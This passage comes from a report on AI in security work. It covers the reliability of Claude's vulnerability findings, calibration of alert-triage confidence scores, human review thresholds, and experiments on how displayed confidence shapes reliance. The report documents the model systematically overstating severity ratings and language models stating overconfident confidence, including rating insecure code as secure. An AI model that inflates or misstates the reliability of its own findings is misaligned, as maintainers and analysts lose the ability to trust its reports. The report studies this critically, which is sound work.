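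The firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases, lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. Agreement was much lower on critical ratings, which matter most. The firms kept 170 of those 302 ratings, or 56%.

Even this table probably makes the ratings look better than they are across the whole programme. Of the 1,430 findings in it that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in one of those two levels. In May, the figure was 62.4% of the 1,752 assessed, or 69% excluding invalid findings. Claude's ratings may have improved since then, but much of the gap is more likely due to the table covering only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Severe findings get priority for reporting, so one that a firm has downgraded to medium is less likely to appear there.

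Maintainers were harsher on the model's severity ratings, at least in a small set. Help Net Security reports that 27 of the findings published by May had entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Maintainers and independent raters scored 14 of them differently from the model, which had overstated 13. They kept only one of its eight critical ratings. One of the other seven was for a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running long automated tasks. Its maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. People rate severity inconsistently too, but random inconsistency would not make 13 of 14 differences go in the same direction. Maintainers know how organisations run their software, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company will generally defer to them on severity.

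### The check of 198 reports

The programme's first public claim, in April, rested on fewer reviews. Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts had checked 198 reports, and that the experts gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. They wrote that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

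Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" was extrapolated from just 198 manual reviews. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card, the safety document published with the model, gave neither a false-positive rate nor a breakdown by severity.

The main problem with the sample of 198 findings is that reviewers saw the most severe findings first. A larger sample chosen the same way would have had the same fault, whereas a random sample of 198 would have estimated the rate of exact agreement to within about five percentage points. The check also measured agreement on severity, not the share of findings that are real. The May figures support the doubts about the ratings, since more than a third of the findings rated high or critical did not stay at those levels.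 They also show that the critics could be too dismissive, because 1,094 findings had by then been confirmed as high or critical.

### Too few people to check

Anthropic's dashboard describes human triage as "the rate limiting step". Between 22 May and 2 November, the firms reviewed about 190 candidates a week while Claude added about 640. At that rate of review, clearing the backlog would take more than three years even if Claude found nothing new. Reporting and patching are also constraints. Anthropic had confirmed flaws in May that it had not yet reported, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down so they could write patches.

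One response has been to leave the checking to maintainers. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 went to them without an outside review. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. This removes the queue at the security firms but moves the work to maintainers. The Atlantic Council had already warned that the large number of reports was pushing maintainers close to the limit of what they could handle.

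### What follows for the unreviewed candidates

Based on the November counts alone, the overall share of valid candidates could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed are valid, to 99%, if all of them are. Anthropic's estimate in May that the model was on track for nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities also depends on an assumption about unreviewed findings. It multiplies 6,202 findings by 62.4%, which assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resemble the 1,752 assessed ones. Without that assumption, the total could have been anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

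Some evidence suggests that the true rate is well above the minimum. Many candidates are memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Carlini and colleagues note that an automatic checker can confirm these errors, and that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid. However, all 97 were rated high or critical, so the test provides little evidence about the lower-rated majority.

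The best evidence on unreviewed candidates comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg, who leads the project, writes that it received 45 unreviewed reports in November, 44 rated low and one medium. The maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as no bug at all. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The share of valid reports is therefore 91% if ordinary bugs count and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Other projects might accept more reports as vulnerabilities, because curl has recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability and its code has had unusually thorough scrutiny. It would still be unwise to assume that 94% of the remaining candidates are vulnerabilities their maintainers would recognise.

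Anthropic could settle much of this with a small random sample, because valid findings are common here, unlike attacks among a SOC's alerts. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen candidates would give the share that are valid to within about five percentage points, and would take about two weeks at the firms' recent pace. However, reviewers would spend those weeks mostly on minor findings while severe ones waited. A buyer of any vulnerability finder could ask for the same kind of sample, with maintainers making the final decision on whether each finding is valid.

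Reviewing candidates would not show which flaws Claude failed to find. An earlier scan of curl found one low-severity vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed over whether this reflected badly on the model or well on curl. Stenberg says the project has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026. Its developers may have fixed some of them before that scan or introduced some afterwards, but the scan probably missed others. Someone could find out by checking when each one entered the code.

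## Calibrating scores and choosing which findings people review

Error rates describe a tool's findings as a group, but a team that can't review everything also has to choose which individual findings to review. Confidence scores, the numbers or phrases meant to indicate how likely each finding is to be right, can guide that choice. However, a score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack. Many detectors' scores only rank cases, and developers may give rare attacks extra weight in training, which pushes scores up. A language model asked for its confidence generates a number the same way it generates any other text. Until someone checks, there is no reason to expect that number to match how often the model is right.

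Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 prove to be real. Calibration is different from accuracy, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a tool that gives every case the same score can be perfectly calibrated. The hypothetical team's tool could score each of its 10,000 daily alerts at 0.001. That would match the actual rate of 10 attacks per 10,000 alerts, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which alerts to open.

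### Measuring calibration

Suppose a tool scores 100 alerts, and a thorough investigation establishes which are real.

| Score | Alerts | Real | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the score along the bottom and the observed share up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the 0.6 group is on the line and the 0.9 group is well below it, so the tool is overconfident at the top of its range.

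Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap across bins of cases with similar scores, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Each bin here holds half the sample, so the ECE is (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0), or 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an alert's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a real attack and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The Brier score for these 100 alerts is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from scoring every alert at 0.5. Changing the 0.9s to 0.7 would lower it to 0.225. Scoring all 100 alerts at 0.65 would bring the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would be slightly higher, at about 0.228, because the tool would no longer separate the stronger group from the weaker one.

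Both measures can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose the hypothetical team's tool scores its 109 daily flags at 0.9 and scores everything else correctly. Only 9 of the flags are attacks, so the gap in that bin is about 0.82. But the bin holds only about 1% of the alerts, so the ECE is 0.009, which looks excellent. A team should ask for the gap among high-scoring alerts separately, along with the number of alerts used to calculate it. If 70% of 50 alerts turn out to be attacks, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 56% to 81%. The choice of bins also affects the result, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes that binned estimates of calibration error are biased.

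### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling adjusts all scores with a single number, the temperature *T*. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by *T* and converts back:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), and corrected log-odds = log-odds ÷ *T*.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Turning the 0.9s in the example into 0.7 takes a temperature of about 2.6, but that also turns the 0.6s, which were already right, into 0.54. Temperature scaling can't change the order of the cases or move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling is similar but adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down.

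Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can map each range of scores to any value as long as a higher score never gets a lower value. In the example, it would change 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged. Because it is so flexible, it needs more data. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) describes it as less stable than temperature scaling when the calibration set is small. If the three highest-scoring cases in the set all happen to be attacks, isotonic regression will map every score in that range to 1.0, which means certainty, based on only three alerts.

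Both methods need labelled cases that the developers did not use for training, and a further set to check the result. In a SOC the labels are usually reviewers' verdicts, so the corrected score predicts what a reviewer would conclude, which may be wrong. If reviewers opened only flagged alerts, the team can learn little from the correction about unflagged ones.

No calibration method is always best. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared several on data about customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression did best on four of five models. Temperature scaling failed on groups of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class. The data is remote from security, but alert classifiers often use groups of decision trees too. Platt scaling slightly worsened some models that were already well calibrated, so a team should compare any correction with the raw scores.

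### Correcting for a different base rate

A tool can be perfectly calibrated in testing and badly wrong in use, because test data usually contain far more attacks than a real queue. Suppose 10% of the test cases were attacks and a score of 0.90 really did mean 90%. In the hypothetical team's queue, 0.1% of alerts are attacks. If attacks and benign events otherwise look the same in both places, the correction is

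new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

An alert with a 90% chance of being an attack in the test has odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 in the test to 1/999 in the queue, so the alert's odds in the queue are 9 × (9 ÷ 999), or about 0.081, which is a chance of about 7.5%. An alert would need a test score of 0.999 to have a 90% chance of being an attack in the queue.

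A test base rate of 10% is realistic. In UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, the two public datasets that recent studies of alert triage use most, roughly 11% and 20% of cases, respectively, are attacks. But at the Illinois SOC, successful attacks caused only about 0.01% of alerts.

The assumption behind the formula often fails. A new backup program can create harmless alerts unlike any in the test data, and attackers change their methods. The formula gives a much better starting point than the raw score, but the team still has to check it against its own recent cases.

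### How well calibrated current tools are

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike trained a language model to reason about alerts from Windows machines and label each one malicious or benign. When a model labels alerts without reasoning first, the probability it assigns to the word "malicious" can serve as a confidence score. Reasoning makes that score uninformative, because the model has usually written its conclusion before it produces the label. It then assigns the matching label a probability close to 1, whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

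The researchers therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and to estimate the chance that the label was correct. An untrained model's confidence stayed close to 0.73 for every case, so no verdict cleared a strict threshold.

Analysts at the SOC said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. The researchers set a threshold that achieved 98.0% on two weeks of alerts. On the following week's alerts, only 90.8% of those closed were benign, so the share of wrong closures rose from 2% to about 9%. A simpler model that gave labels without reasoning held up better, at 98.3%, but it closed only 22% of the benign alerts, compared with 65% for the first model. A threshold can therefore go out of date within a week, although one test week isn't enough to tell how large the drift usually is. Khanna and colleagues recommend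 continued monitoring and regular recalibration.

The 98% target is also less safe than it sounds. The paper's results for other models imply that about 61% of the test alerts were malicious. If so, the system closed about 4% of the malicious alerts. In a queue where 0.1% of alerts are attacks, even a tool that closed everything would meet the 98% target. Where attacks are rare, the team should instead limit the share of attacks that the tool may close.

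There is less evidence on conventional detectors. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied calibration, warnings about uncertain cases and cost-based thresholds to two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15. They report that the cost of errors fell by orders of magnitude, but a cost-based threshold can achieve much of that reduction without calibration. The study was a simulation with no analysts.

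Language models' stated confidence looks unreliable more generally. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models how sure they were of their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), three models consistently overestimated the chance that code they had written was secure. Some insecure code received a confidence of 0.8 or more, so it would skip human review at an organisation that used 0.8 as its cut-off. Neither study tested alert triage, so their results are a reason to check a triage tool's scores rather than evidence that the scores are wrong.

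### When a review is worth its cost

A calibrated probability still doesn't determine who should look at a case. Anna and Ben compared the expected loss from closing the laptop alert with the cost of an examination, but they assumed that the examination would catch any infection. In practice a reviewer may miss the attack, so a review removes only part of that loss. When the tool proposes to close an alert, the team should therefore send it to a person if

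probability of attack × reviewer's chance of catching it × cost of a miss > cost of review.

Suppose a review takes one hour, which is roughly what Khanna and colleagues report for CrowdStrike's analysts. The reviewer recognises 80% of attacks, and a missed attack creates 500 hours of work. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.25%. Reviewing an alert with a 7.5% chance of being an attack saves an average of 30 hours of work for the hour it takes. Reviewing one with a 0.1% chance saves an average of only 0.4 hours, so the team should let the tool close it.

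The base-rate correction can reverse the decision about whether to review an alert. An alert that scored 0.10 in the test has an actual chance of only 0.1% in the hypothetical queue. Without the correction, the team would think reviewing it saved 40 hours.

Under this rule, careless review raises the probability of attack at which a case is worth reviewing. If reviewers recognise only 40% of attacks when they can see that the tool has called a case benign, each review prevents half as much loss and the threshold doubles to 0.5%. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no loss, so no probability is high enough to justify the time. The recognition rate should be specific to the kind of case, since a reviewer who is good at recognising malware may be poor at recognising a stolen password.

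Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts and each mistake wastes four hours, a review effectively takes 1.2 hours, and the threshold rises to 0.3%. When the tool proposes to act rather than to close an alert, the purpose of review is to prevent action on a harmless alert. A person should check before the tool isolates a machine if the chance that the alert is harmless, times the reviewer's chance of noticing, times the cost of a needless shutdown, exceeds the cost of checking, including any damage an intruder could do during the delay.

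### When there isn't enough staff time

If a team doesn't have time for every worthwhile review, it should rank cases by the loss that an hour of review would prevent. Suppose the team has 50 hours and the following cases are waiting.

| Kind of case | Cases | Chance of attack | Reviewer catches it | Cost of a miss | Review time each | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important servers | 10 | 2% | 80% | 1,000 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
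| Unusual logins | 30 | 5% | 50% | 200 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Office laptops | 40 | 1% | 80% | 200 hours | 30 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Machines with missing logs | 10 | 10% | 10% | 500 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |

Every case passes the basic rule, but reviewing them all would take 90 hours. The best use of 50 hours is to review the servers and the logins, which avoids an expected loss of 310 hours. If the team started with the cases most likely to be attacks, it would review the machines with missing logs and then the logins, and would avoid only 200 hours. Reviewers can do little about an attack that left no record they can see, so the team would do better to restore the logs.

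Managers can also use the table to make staffing decisions. One more hour of review would go to the laptops and avoid 3.2 hours of loss. Reviewers should still spend some of their existing hours on randomly chosen cases, because the ranking relies on estimates that only those cases can correct.

These calculations treat each review as separate, but a long queue delays every case in it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that pass cases to experts with limited capacity, so the downside of sending one more case depends on how busy the experts are. The system learns only from the cases it sends, and only after the experts finish reviewing them. A SOC has the same problem on a busy day, when it should raise its threshold for review and it learns about mistakes late.

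### Fixed thresholds and abstention

Most published triage systems use a simpler method than the cost rule. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model returns a verdict of malicious, benign or "needs review", with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system closes alerts judged benign using a confidence threshold of 0.7 in one configuration and 0.9 in another.

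A fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit. But if 0.7 were a calibrated probability, the system would close alerts with up to a 30% chance of being attacks. Using the figures above, closing an alert with a 30% chance would save one hour of review and give up 120 hours of expected benefit. The real risk may be far lower because attacks are rare, or higher if the model is overconfident. Nobody can tell without checking how many closed alerts were attacks. A single threshold for the whole network also applies the same standard to a visitor's tablet and the payroll server.

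A model's confidence scores still need that comparison even when its prompt is careful, because telling a model to calibrate its confidence doesn't establish that it has. For example, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that reserves a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. The prompt also includes a warning that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no human review, and that failing to find related threats isn't enough to justify that verdict. These instructions are sensible for an analyst too.

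A tool abstains when it gives no verdict on a finding. The "needs review" option above is one form of abstention, and the Companion's "uncertain" drafts served a similar purpose at the university. Abstention works only if someone reviews those cases, because they can be the most dangerous. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, tested DeepCase, a research system that groups similar sequences of alerts and leaves unfamiliar ones unscored. On simulated attacks, it left an average of 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored, and 6,389 of those, about three-quarters, were malicious. DeepCase's recall was 93.2% on the alerts it scored but 67.0% on all alerts. A buyer should ask which figure a vendor is quoting.

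### Learning when to defer

Learned deferral trains a second model to decide whether to accept the first model's answer or pass the case to a person. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) compared it with a fixed threshold. Four classifiers gave each alert a priority, from normal to critical. The fixed threshold accepted a priority if at least three classifiers agreed and deferred the alert otherwise. The learned version used an agent that improved by trial and error. It gained points for deferring an alert whose priority was wrong and lost points for deferring one whose priority was right.

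The test simulated twelve weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took 1 to 4.5 minutes each depending on severity. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy on critical alerts was 84.1% without deferral, 86.4% with the fixed rule and 97.7% with the agent.

On CICIDS2017, the agent correctly prioritized every critical alert it handled, but it handled only 63% of all critical alerts before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the classifiers' priorities, which were much less accurate. In a comparison on equal numbers of alerts, the agent left 4 high-priority alerts with the wrong priority, while the fixed rule left 206. The agent also left 992 harmless alerts marked as threats, while the fixed rule left 48. Jalalvand and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff, and it probably is for most SOCs.

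The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning, because the agent's version first sorted alerts by predicted severity and, on UNSW-NB15, skipped those that the classifiers labeled normal. The fixed rule did neither, but a team could add both steps to a fixed threshold. On UNSW-NB15, the agent's deferrals fell by 37% over the twelve weeks, but it still deferred more alerts than the fixed rule did, so the claim that learned deferral reduces workload needs qualifying.

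The points awarded also affect which alerts the system should defer. Deferring an alert with the wrong priority earned 9 points if the alert was critical and 1 if it was harmless, while an unnecessary deferral lost 5. Ignoring later rewards, deferral therefore earns points on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 36% for a critical alert and 83% for a harmless one. A SOC that expects to spend hundreds of hours dealing with a missed attack would want to defer at a much lower chance of a mistake. The researchers say that teams can change these values, and a team adopting such a system should base them on its own losses from missed attacks and unnecessary reviews.

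The largest limitation is that the analyst's answers came from the datasets' labels, so they were always right. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls this system the most complete of its kind for SOCs, but lists inconsistent preferences among analysts as an open problem for the approach. An agent that learns from analysts who disagree gets contradictory feedback.

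### Learning from analysts at Sophos

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues describe, learned from analysts at Sophos, a security company that monitors networks for many customers. The analysts either close an alert or add it to an investigation, and AACT predicts which they will do. It mainly uses how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. It also uses their decisions about other alerts involving the same user or machine. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below a threshold, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it.

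Over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To find its mistakes, Sophos sent people a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts the system would otherwise have closed. Sophos puts the false-negative rate at 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. That rate usually means the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. In the model's development data, about 13% of alerts went to an investigation. If the same proportion of the 3.1 million alerts deserved one, the system would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700.

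Most of these did little harm, according to Turcotte and colleagues, because in all but two cases the same incident produced other alerts that the system passed on. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since it covers a working SOC and includes a check on closed alerts. But it is largely the company's own account, and it judges AACT's decisions by what Sophos's analysts would have done. If they routinely dismiss some kind of attack, AACT will too, and those dismissals will count as correct in the sample.

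### How reviewers' mistakes become the tool's

AACT missed two incidents entirely, both because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. Any tool that learns from analysts' verdicts can repeat one person's mistake on later alerts.

Suppose a category has 1,000 alerts, 4 of which are attacks, and analysts recognise only 2. A tool trained on their verdicts will put the chance of an attack at 0.2%, although it is really 0.4%. If the team reviews only alerts that score at least 0.25%, it will stop reviewing the whole category. The tool then gets no new verdicts that could correct its estimate, and the team records no further attacks in that category. The tool can appear perfectly calibrated throughout, because the team checks its scores against the same mistaken verdicts.

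Sophos removes alerts that AACT closed from the training data so that the model doesn't learn from its own decisions. It also gets fresh human verdicts from the sampled alerts. Customers report many labelling mistakes, usually before the next round of training. The live system is more vulnerable to these mistakes because it updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes, long before anyone corrects the errors. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. Weighting by experience needs testing, since experience did not reliably predict better explanations in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues. Weighting by agreement works only if the analysts judged the alerts independently.

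Jalalvand and colleagues' design is more fragile because it stores every verdict and automatically applies it to matching alerts, with no way to revise it. This was harmless in their simulation because the analyst never erred. They suggest that several analysts check an alert before the system stores the verdict, or that experts audit the stored verdicts.

A high false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a model's training labels were poor. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a financial company where one analyst spent two days a week looking for employees who emailed work documents to themselves. An outside vendor trained a model on the analyst's results, and 96% of the emails it flagged were false alarms. The researchers suspected the labels, but a low base rate alone could have produced the same figure.

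A team that reuses verdicts should record whether the reviewer had seen the tool's answer. Verdicts reached without seeing it are the best for training and calibration, because a draft that the reviewer approved may do little more than repeat the tool's answer. The team should also set an expiry date on verdicts that depend on local facts, since a scan that was legitimate last year may have no owner now.

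### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

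Most SOC tools probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The duties could apply to a tool that watches staff, because the list also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A company that used a tool like the email model to judge its employees should take legal advice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

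In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. In its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence, which covers both using AI for cyber defence and protecting AI systems. Neither the Act nor the NIST framework sets a confidence threshold or a number of cases to review, so each organisation has to choose and justify its own.

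## Displaying confidence and uncertainty

Once a team has calibrated its tool's scores, the screen should always show the chance that an alert is an attack, whichever verdict the tool gives. A label such as "Malicious, 90%" is ambiguous because the percentage could mean that chance, the chance that the verdict is right, or how serious the attack would be. The confusion is most dangerous on alerts that look harmless. An analyst may take "Benign, 99% confident" as permission to close the alert, even though it leaves a 1% chance of an attack. In the earlier example, a one-hour review was worthwhile when the chance of an attack was above 0.25%, so this alert is worth reviewing at four times that threshold.

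### Six formats for the same estimate

If an alert has about a 7% chance of being an attack, the card could show this in several ways, each of which can be misread in its own way.

| Format | What the card shows | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 7% | The figure is an exact measurement |
| Band | Low (under 10%) | A 9% alert and a 0.1% alert deserve the same treatment |
| Verbal phrase | Probably harmless | "Probably" means the same to everyone |
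| Frequency | Of 100 past alerts like this, 7 were attacks | The past alerts resemble this one in every way that matters |
| Range | 3% to 14% | The true figure can't lie outside the range |
| No estimate | Cannot tell: login records missing | The tool found nothing wrong |

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) says that people often find words more natural than numbers for conveying uncertainty, but that numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that there is no simple way to convert a phrase into a probability, so when analysts hand cases to each other, one may read "unlikely" as 20% when the other meant something else. Showing each label with its numeric range avoids this ambiguity but hides differences within the range. For example, if alerts are worth reviewing above a probability of 0.25%, a "low"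 label for 0 to 10% covers both alerts to close and alerts to investigate.

A range shows how much evidence supports the estimate. If 7 of 100 past alerts were attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. If 1 of 12 was an attack, it runs from about 1% to 35%, although "7%" and "8%" would look equally reliable on a card. The range affects the decision only if it crosses a threshold. Both ends of 3% to 14% are far above the 0.25% review threshold, so the analyst should review the alert either way. If reviewers found no attacks among 300 similar alerts, showing "0%" on the card would be misleading because the upper limit is about 1%, which is above the threshold.

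"Cannot tell" is useful if it comes with a reason. Analysts at the university SOC settled most of the Companion's uncertain drafts themselves, often because they knew something about the campus that the tool didn't. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also recommends that models explain why they are unsure. But an explanation may not make people more cautious. In an experiment with roughly 200 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no measurable difference to their confidence. In a SOC, the reason is more valuable for showing analysts what to fetch, such as missing login records.

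### Confidence that changed reliance but not accuracy

Experiments on confidence and uncertainty displays measure trust (how reliable people say the tool is), reliance (how often they follow it) and accuracy (how often their final decisions are right). Any one of these can change without the others changing.

For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, spread evenly across model confidence levels from 50% to 100%. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw how often the model was right about similar people,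 worded as "correct N times out of 10".

Participants who didn't see the model's confidence score chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score chose the model's answer significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. The display therefore made reliance more selective, as intended, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

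Zhang and colleagues suggest, correctly, that people and the model found the same cases hard. The study's design also made improvement harder. The model was right on 75% of cases and the participants on 65%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Because there were only two possible answers, one of them had to be right whenever a person and the model disagreed. The model was therefore right in most disagreements, even when it was least confident, and people would have done best to always switch to its answer. A high confidence score could help them do that, but they seldom disagreed with the model on those cases, and a low score could only encourage them to keep an answer that was more likely to be wrong.

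An analyst who knows something the tool doesn't can make better use of a low confidence score. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by telling some participants one fact the model lacked, marital status. The extra fact made no significant difference, perhaps because it gave them too small an advantage.

The researchers used a frequency because earlier work found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They didn't compare it with a percentage, so the result supports showing confidence but doesn't show that a frequency is the best way to do it. For a SOC, the better argument for a frequency is that anyone can check it. "Of 100 past alerts like this" has to refer to 100 actual tickets, and an analyst can ask which ones they were.

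### When the percentage is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the first of two experiments, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three choices, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

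| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate (how often people took the advice) | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The groups behaved differently, but their ratings of trust did not differ significantly, so asking these participants whether they trusted the tool would not have revealed the problem. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high. Guessing at random among "too low", "about right" and "too high" would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group.

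The second experiment gave another 126 people feedback on every practice case and told them whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also trusted its answers less, even though the answers were as good as before, and rejected more correct advice. Performance with the AI did not improve significantly. A warning that "scores from this tool tend to run high" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

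### What people read into a language model's wording

Analysts can often judge a language model's confidence only from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal probability.

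The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations did not convey most of the useful information about reliability in the internal probabilities.

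The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave the lowest estimates to explanations that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words. A triage tool that writes four paragraphs about every alert may therefore persuade analysts by length alone.

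Matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal probability narrowed the gap, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test this as a separate condition. They simulated it by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match. Participants also gave their own answers to multiple-choice questions, and matching did not make those answers more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

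A caveat that is the same in every report can't help analysts decide which verdicts to trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. A tool that adds "this may require further investigation" to every report will lower reliance on its good and bad verdicts alike.

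Some tools mark doubtful passages instead. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks at different levels of detail in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find errors. Marking it on relationships between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. People may assume that someone has already checked the unmarked passages. In a SOC report, a mark should prompt the analyst to open the source, and the report shouldn't imply that the tool has verified unmarked text.

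### How the tool's confidence affects the analyst's

Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make income predictions in three stages of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first stage, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

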